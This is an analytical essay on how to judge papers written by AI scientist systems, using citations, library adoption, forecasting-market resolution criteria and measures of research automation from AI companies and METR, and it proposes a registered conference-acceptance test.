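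Citation counts are also a poor guide to whether a finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers whose experiments three large projects had repeated, covering psychology, economics and the general journals Nature and Science. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap remained after the failures were published, and only 12% of later citations of the nonreplicable papers mentioned the failure.

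Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results, but they could not test this. A blog post named after their paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), objects that a single replication above or below a statistical threshold cannot settle whether a finding is replicable. It also points out that the press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". One reader commented that the citation gap could arise without lenient reviewers, because surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention.

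None of the 80 papers was about machine learning, where anyone with the code can check a result more easily. Still, criticism may not reduce citations in other fields either. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala studied critical comments that the American Economic Review published between 2010 and 2020. The original papers' citations did not change, even when a comment had found a substantive problem.

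An AI paper with many citations could therefore still be wrong, so evaluators should rerun its code before counting its citations. Expert doubt is another warning sign, and it takes less work to check. In the 2021 study, experts bet on which of the 80 findings would replicate, and the papers they doubted had more citations on average, so a specialist's doubts deserve more weight than a high citation count.

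### Citations of the accepted AI papers

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often accepted AI-written papers and human-written papers from the same venues are cited. Anyone who makes one will first have to separate citations that use a paper's finding from those that mention the paper because an AI wrote it. A simple test is to imagine that a person had written the cited paper. If the citing sentence would then lose its point, the citation is of the second kind.

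Sakana AI's withdrawn workshop paper, the best-known case, has no citations to count because it has no published version for other researchers to cite. They cite reports about the system instead. For example, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) mentions The AI Scientist-v2's workshop score in an appendix on "epistemic pollution", in a sentence that leaves out the workshop paper's finding about neural networks. Many such citations would show that people are interested in automated research or worried about it.

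*The More You Automate, the Less You See* similarly lists Autoscience's announcement about Carl and Intology's technical report on Zochi among its references.

Two papers commonly credited to Zochi have received citations for their content. Because papers list people as authors, anyone counting should first confirm with Intology that Zochi wrote them. One is *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a way to adapt a language model to several skills by editing its internal representations. It reports a 93.94% win rate on a test of following instructions, against 86.30% for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. *HEFT* (2025), a paper on a related way to adapt models, cites the method as an answer to interference between skills, in half a sentence of its survey of earlier work.

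The second paper, Tempest, describes a way to test whether chatbots keep to their safety rules over a long conversation. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) re-implemented the method and applied it to newer models, the kind of use that citation counts are meant to measure. If the replicators had no connection with Intology, this is better evidence of the paper's value than a favourable review, because they spent their own time and computing power on the method.

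| Citing work | What it cites | Kind of citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* | Reports on The AI Scientist-v2 | AI event |
| *The More You Automate, the Less You See* | Company documents on Carl and Zochi | AI event |
| *HEFT* | Compositional fine-tuning paper credited to Zochi | Mention of the method |
| *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* | Tempest, credited to Zochi | Use of the method |

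These four examples don't show how common each kind is. A full comparison would list every citation of the AI papers, remove those about the event, and sort the citations of human papers from the same venue in the same way. Most citations of human papers are probably mentions too.

### Delay, small numbers and inflated counts

Citations accumulate slowly compared with how fast AI develops. Workshop papers from ICLR 2025, held in April 2025, reached 16 months only in August 2026. A paper presented at ICML in July 2026 will not reach that age until November 2027, when its developer will probably be using much newer models. Hoepner and colleagues left out venues from 2024 onwards because early counts vary too much.

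Late evidence of use can still help a forecaster judge the next announcement. If the 2025 papers turn out to be used as much as the human-written papers accepted alongside them, an acceptance in 2027 deserves more weight.

There are also very few AI papers. Even if they attracted citations exactly as human papers do, a set of four would have a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of including none in the top quarter of their venue by citations. It would take 11 papers to bring that chance below 5%, and the set could not leave out papers that attracted little interest.

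Software also makes citation counts easier to inflate. If 165 of the 166 FARS papers cited the remaining one, it would have more citations than about 98.6% of the 1,527 papers that Su and colleagues followed, only 22 of which passed 150. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but counts should exclude citations from the same authors, company or system.

Citations that a language model inserted into other authors' papers are harder to remove from the count. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations in about 1% of papers at AI conferences, and most of these papers had only one. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) looked at the 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences and found 38 references whose titles did not exist at the cited location. No authors acknowledged using AI to generate citations, though all four conferences required them to disclose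 AI use.

Invented references don't add to any real paper's citation count, but they show that some authors don't check their bibliographies. Such authors would also leave in real references that a model suggested and nobody read. Those do add to citation counts, and software that looks for invented references can't detect them.

Total citations are probably rising as well, because every additional paper adds its own references. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that submissions to the journal Organization Science rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and attribute nearly all of the increase to AI-generated writing. Comparing papers within one venue and cycle corrects for general growth in citations, but not for a language model's tendency to suggest some papers more often than others.

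### Predicting citations instead of waiting

Hoepner and colleagues propose avoiding the delay by training a model on past papers and using its predicted citations to score AI-generated research. Given only the titles and abstracts of two papers, their model picked the one with more citations 60% of the time for NeurIPS, 65% for ICLR and 67% for a collection of papers on language processing, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the rest of the paper or its references barely helped.

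The model picks the right paper 65% of the time, which could help a developer decide which of many drafts to read first. Its predictions have a more basic weakness as evidence about a finished paper, because they are based on the text and do not record whether anybody used the work.

The model also cannot tell a true claim from a false one. Hoepner and colleagues found that boasts about results, such as "a speedup compared to state-of-the-art systems", raised its scores. As with Sakana's automated reviewer, nobody knows how accurate the model is on AI-generated papers.

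*MIRAI* (2026) has a language model score recent papers for likely impact and uses the top 5% as starting points for generating new research. Choosing promising starting points is reasonable, and human researchers do it too. But a high predicted impact for the resulting papers would partly reflect that selection, so only actual citations could show whether the method worked.

### Adoption in code, training recipes and deployed models

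Cortes and Lawrence note that citations miss adoption in industry. In machine learning, adoption can create a dated public record much sooner than citations do. If a paper proposes a better way to train a model, someone can add it to a widely used code library within weeks. The library's maintainers then have to keep it working, and users will complain if it fails.

How much this shows depends on how far the adoption went:

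- A library offers the method as an option. This is weak evidence, since maintainers may accept an option that hardly anyone will use.
- The library makes the method its default, so users get it unless they switch it off. Maintainers have a strong reason to test it first.
- Another organisation includes the method in the published training recipe for one of its models, ideally with a test of how the model does without it.
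- A company uses the method in a model that it has deployed to customers. Outsiders seldom learn of this unless the company discloses it.

The adopter's independence matters at every level. When a developer adds its own system's method to its own code, this provides little evidence beyond the original announcement. Commercial users are also more likely to adopt methods that are cheap and convenient, so an important explanation of why networks fail may never appear in any software library.

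Most human papers never reach a major library either, so the AI papers' lack of adoption is only weak evidence that they are less useful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the human papers at a venue reach one within a year. Four equally useful AI papers would then have an 81% chance of no adoption in that time. One adoption would be much more informative, because at least one among the four is about nine times as likely if AI papers match the 5% human rate as if their rate is only 0.5%. As with acceptances, the count has to include every AI paper, even those the venue rejected.

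No independent adoption of this kind appears to be on record for the AI papers accepted in 2025. Checking would take an afternoon and would involve searching the main libraries for each method's name, seeing who added it and when, and doing the same for a random sample of human papers from the same venue. Companies that use AI-generated methods in their own models could supply better evidence by publishing the model's results with and without the method, but this would reveal part of a training recipe.

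## Setting a milestone that would matter for forecasting automated research

Citations and adoption take a year or more to accumulate, but people who forecast automated research want an event they can date sooner. Some forecasting sites have chosen the acceptance of an AI-written paper at a major conference. Whether this is a useful milestone depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules a site uses to settle a question.

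### Questions that turn on the author list

On the prediction market Kalshi, *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) would have resolved Yes if NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR had published a paper before 2026 that "lists an AI as an author". Preprints did not count. People traded about $30,000 on it, and it resolved No. The acceptances that companies announced in 2025 did not count because the papers listed only people as authors, and such papers would not have counted even if ICLR had accepted them to its main track.

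Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* extends the same question to the end of 2027. In June 2026, 118 volunteer forecasters on the site put the chance at 63%. The forecast was 80% in September 2025, according to the related questions listed beside Tamay (2019), a Metaculus question about paper counts.

The forecast therefore fell by 17 points over nine months in which AI scientist systems improved. This makes sense if forecasters are mostly predicting conference rules rather than AI ability. ICML requires every author to have an OpenReview account by the abstract deadline, and OpenReview validates new accounts, which makes the requirement hard for a program to meet. NeurIPS 2026 does not allow software as an author, so a Yes probably depends on one of the three conferences changing its policy in 2027 or overlooking an entry. One permissive venue is enough, so forecasters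 should read the 2027 author rules of all three before looking at any AI system.

A question that depends on the author list can resolve incorrectly in either direction. It would resolve Yes if a researcher did all the work herself and listed a chatbot as an author as a joke, provided the organisers allowed it, but not if a system wrote fifty accepted papers under its developers' names. Kalshi's rules also named the conferences without mentioning workshops. AutoResearch 2026, a workshop proposed for NeurIPS, planned a track for AI-authored papers but would not publish them in formal proceedings, so traders could have argued over whether such a paper counts.

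Two older Metaculus questions have the same weakness. *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) covers publication in one of the 50 highest-ranked scientific journals, and it can be answered only if somebody admits that AI wrote the paper. Its median date was June 2029 in January 2025 and September 2028 that August, when there were only 23 forecasters and the middle range ran from December 2025 to June 2033. *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about *Annals of Mathematics*, and its median in January 2025 was May 2030. OpenAI's model has since solved the unit distance problem, and some mathematicians thought *Annals* would have accepted the proof from a human. If *Annals* published it under the names of OpenAI's staff, the question would stay open.

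### What AI researchers expected in 2023

A survey can ask about ability directly, without relying on the author list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports forecasts that the research project AI Impacts collected in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to "replicate" a machine learning paper by around 2035 and to "research and write" one by around 2042. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to try.

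That definition settles authorship and disclosure, but it depends on what a laboratory could do if it tried, which nobody can observe. It also doesn't specify how good the paper must be. If a workshop paper is good enough, the respondents' forecast date was about 17 years too late, but if the system has to produce main-track papers reliably, the forecast is still unresolved.

Respondents expected software to replicate papers seven years before it could write them, but so far the order looks closer to the reverse. A paper written by software passed workshop peer review in 2025, while the best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested in 2026 reproduced only 15% of results when it had to write the code itself. This is probably because reviewers judge the text, whereas a replication has to produce the right result.

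AI Impacts does not appear to have published newer answers to these two questions. Opinions can change quickly from one survey to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 19-year figure predates AI scientist systems, so it is more useful as a record of what surprised people than as a forecast.

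### From an accepted paper to faster AI progress

A system that reliably wrote good papers would not necessarily speed up AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models what would have to happen for progress to accelerate. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. For example, the computing needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

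The loop has three steps:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.
2. More capable models add to research effort. Each point on the index has recently added about 9%.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the model treats the return as one for one.

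Progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing if a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raised research effort at least 2.7-fold. That requires each point to add at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). At 9%, research effort rises only about 1.8-fold, and the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the return has been rising.

An accepted paper is relevant to this loop only if the work behind it contributes to the second step at a company that trains leading models. Several things can prevent that.

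Between August and November 2026, AI agents in 35 laboratories published 936 studies on alphaXiv. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, two AI judges scored 202 of these papers and comparable human preprints without knowing which were which.

| Criterion, out of 10 | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
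| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' papers averaged 8.1 across the four criteria, against 7.3 for the human papers. But Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 20% of the agents' papers. Left to themselves, the agents tended to work on small open-weight models and slight variations of existing benchmarks. A venue that rewarded careful execution could accept hundreds of such papers without any effect on how companies train their best models. The judges were language models, which may favor text like their own, but that bias would make the agents' deficit in novelty more convincing.

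Computing power can also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, a system that supplies more ideas only adds to the backlog. Uneven progress also limits the gains. Suppose two parts of training each cost 1 unit, and AI cuts the cost of one to a tenth. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part became free, training would be only twice as efficient unless the other part also improved.

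People also have to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In the alphaXiv experiment, people set the general directions and budgets, then had to sort through the papers to decide which findings deserved attention. Accepted papers have the same problem, since a training team can't tell from a conference programme which of 6,000 papers to try.

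Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable only when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. An accepted paper may not meet that standard if it took a hundred discarded projects and a week of an engineer's time, and the announcement usually won't include the figures needed to check.

Finally, papers cover only part of what researchers do. Anthropic has reported that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, wrote a post about that figure, and one commenter described a limit on the gains. If half of an engineer's time went to tasks other than coding, and the code is useless until those tasks are done, then useful output can at most double however fast the coding gets. The remaining four-fold increase would be code that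 nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) tries to identify which tasks AI covers, using 207,000 research sessions. Sessions show what people hand over to the model, but not how much of their working time it replaces.

People disagree about how much a known speed-up for researchers would accelerate AI progress as a whole. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and reports that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about forty times given an observed uplift of four. A forecast that goes from papers to AI progress is therefore subject to this disagreement as well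 as uncertainty about the papers themselves.

### How far a stronger result moved forecasters

One small study shows how useful a much better milestone than acceptance would be for forecasting. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure of progress was effective compute, which combines more computing with better algorithms. They then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI had passed certain tests.

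| Assumption | Specialists, median | Superforecasters, median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and about 1 for the specialists, perhaps because many of the specialists already expected the result. Both groups thought that beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, would be uninformative for the same reason. However, the specialists thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

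Eighteen people are too few for the exact figures to be reliable, and METR presents the results as only suggestive. Still, a workshop acceptance is a far weaker milestone than AI beating researchers at month-long projects, so it should change a forecast of faster AI progress very little, and by less than these figures imply.

### What companies and evaluators measure instead

AI companies have begun to publish measures of research automation that don't involve papers. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Ghaffary mentions this update in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene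 in more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic worked out the levels from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

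Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, not a rate of progress. If that 26% needed no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff would get through 1.35 times as much work. The true figure could be lower, because people supervise the work that Claude leads, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's admission that there is no standard method and that AI systems help to rate work that AI did. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, adds that other laboratories could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it.

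METR's time horizon comes from outside the AI companies. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Understanding AI describes how METR timed hired programmers, who took about eight hours on one task, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies. The measure can compare very different models, from GPT-2 at about two seconds to GPT-5 at about three hours. METR has now nearly run out of tasks long enough for the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes its estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure. The tasks are also well specified, with results that a program or a person can check, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst where nobody had specified the question.

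METR also spent three months inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and Globaia summarises its findings. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

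This is probably the best public estimate of what forecasters want to know, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and described the missing evidence in general terms.

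| Measure | Latest reading | Who produced it | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research intern | Reached, September 2026 | OpenAI | People choose the tasks and often step in |
| R&D Automation Index | Claude leads 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, partly with its own models | Share of work, no measure of pace |
| Time horizon | At least 16 hours | METR | Well-specified tasks, nearly exhausted |
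| Feedback estimate | 9% a point, against a threshold of 15% | Cunningham and colleagues | Relies on reported uplift among engineers |
| Assessment of Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace | METR, with company data | Most of the key evidence is secret |

The first two measures are self-reported, and the feedback estimate partly is, because its 9% depends on how much faster engineers believe they work. Those beliefs vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times from Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's earlier argument that the risk from automated research was low, partly because the staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much of that argument rested on nonpublic evidence.

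Peer-review acceptance is weak evidence about research automation, but a company can't redact reviewers' decisions. An acceptance rate that a company could not select or edit would be a useful check on these measures.

Cunningham and colleagues also list what companies could publish without revealing much, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Knowing AI's share of advances would improve a forecast more than any number of papers would.

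### Resolution criteria for an acceptance that counts

A forecasting site could put the question like this: "Before 1 January 2029, will an AI scientist system get papers into the main track of a leading machine learning conference at close to the usual rate?" It would resolve Yes if one system met all of these conditions:

1. Before each submission deadline, the developer gives a third party a sealed list of the system's submissions and publishes how many there are.
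2. The developer submits 20 papers in each cycle, and all of them count. A withdrawn paper counts as a rejection.
3. The papers go to the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, signed by people who take responsibility for them.
4. Over all 40 papers, the system's acceptance rate is at least 70% of the rate for other main-track submissions in the same cycles.
5. The developer publishes in advance what people will do and logs everything they do. People may set topics and budgets but may not choose between drafts, edit the text or repair the code.
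6. A team that the developer did not choose re-runs the code of every accepted paper and tests its main claim independently. A paper whose main claim fails counts as a rejection.
7. The system does this in two cycles that start no more than a year apart.
8. The developer states the full cost, including abandoned projects and staff time, for each accepted paper.

Sealing the list keeps reviewers from identifying the system's papers. The conference's programme chairs could hold it, which would also let them refuse the experiment. If no developer registers, the site should annul the question, because a No would not be evidence about AI.

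The numbers in the second and fourth conditions come from the earlier assumption that a strong system's papers are accepted 27% of the time and a weak system's 10%. At a conference that accepts 27% of submissions, 70% of the usual rate means 8 acceptances from 40 papers. The strong system would get at least 8 accepted about 88% of the time and the weak one about 4%, a likelihood ratio of 21. Reaching 8 would therefore raise a 20% forecast that the system is strong to 84%. Twenty papers a cycle is also the most that ICLR will allow one author in 2027.

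The replication condition makes the test harder. If one in ten of the strong system's accepted papers had a false main claim, its chance of a Yes would fall from 88% to 79%. If the rate were 29%, as in the AutoSOTA repositories, the chance would fall to 51%. The test is stricter on the system than on human authors, who don't face this deduction. A fairer version would also audit a random sample of the other accepted papers and deduct their failures, at considerable extra cost.

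The milestone refers to "other submissions" because the comparison group is no longer purely human. NeurIPS mentions that the Pangram detector classified only 1% of accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated, far below the share it flagged among submissions to the position track. Those were different tracks at different stages, so the figure for all main-track submissions is unknown. Comparing papers within the same cycle at least means that a change in the conference's standard affects both groups.

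The cost condition can be set against a rough human benchmark. At ScientistTwo's average of $3,765 a project, 40 papers cost about $151,000, or about $19,000 per acceptance if 8 are accepted. A researcher who costs $150 an hour, spends 103 hours on a paper and gets 27% of papers accepted costs about $57,000 per acceptance. The 103 hours come from short papers on assigned ideas, so the true human cost is probably higher. The system would still be cheaper if its costs doubled, as long as people did not have to spend weeks on its output.

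None of the eight conditions covers importance, so a system could meet them all with correct, competent papers that nobody needs, much like the alphaXiv agents' output. A ninth condition could be a blinded comparison in which experts say whether they would build on the work, but its result would depend on opinion, which forecasting sites avoid where they can.

### The AI Scientist-v2 against these criteria

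The 2025 result by Lu and colleagues is the best documented of the announced acceptances, so it is the fairest to score. The developers did not design their experiment for this purpose, so a low score is not a criticism of it.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered in advance | Workshop organisers agreed to three submissions, with no public register | Partly |
| Every submission counted | The team reported all three, but people had picked them from a larger output | Partly |
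| Main track | A workshop that accepts 70% | No |
| Rate close to that of other submissions | One in three above the threshold, less than half the workshop's rate | No |
| Human input fixed and logged | People filtered outputs at each stage, and the team described this afterwards | No |
| Results replicated | The team checked its own code | No |
| Repeated over two cycles | One workshop, once | No |
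| Full cost stated | An estimate of $140 for a passable paper | Partly |

The system does not fully meet any of the conditions. Carl would do slightly better on the fourth condition, with three of four papers, but worse on registration. Zochi's ACL paper would come closest to meeting the third, although ACL is not on the list of venues.

### Would the answer come too late?

The obvious objection is that the results would come too late. ICML 2026 took three months from its deadline to its decisions. A developer who registered for ICML in January 2027 and for NeurIPS a few months later would have both sets of decisions by about September, and the replications would run into 2028. Anthropic's index rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, so the tested system might be two generations old by the time the site settled the question. The companies with the best systems also have the least reason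 to use staff time on conference papers.

For anyone who must soon decide whether to slow down AI development, the objection is right, and evaluators inside the companies are a better source. It has less force for a forecaster who wants to know whether to believe company claims, because the same companies will make similar claims in 2028. A slow but trustworthy result can also be used to check faster measures. If a system scored well on the companies' own indices but got only 3 of 40 papers into a conference, people would trust the indices less.

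A developer can also run an early, weaker version of this test with ten papers in a single main-track cycle, under the same rules on registration, counting and human input. The system would pass if the conference accepted at least three. Outsiders would do the shorter audit, which takes about 12 hours of human work for ten papers, instead of full replications.

| Test | Accepted papers needed | Strong system passes | Weak system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Reviewers' time |
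| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paper, one acceptance | 1 of 1 | 27% | 10% | 2.7 | 6 to 12 hours |
| Early version | 3 of 10 | 53% | 7% | 7.6 | 60 to 120 hours |
| Full version, before replication | 8 of 40 | 88% | 4% | 21 | 240 to 480 hours |

A pass on the early version would raise a 20% forecast to about 66%. A fail would lower it only to 11%, because the strong system fails nearly half the time. The site would get the result about three months after the deadline.

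Workshops could provide evidence even sooner. AutoResearch 2026 planned to require authors of AI-led papers to declare the system they used, supply the logs, code and prompts, and disclose how much people supervised. If a workshop with such rules also published the number of submissions from each system, outsiders could calculate acceptance rates without data from the companies. However, the bar for acceptance would be lower than in a conference's main track, and reviewers would know that software had done much of the work.
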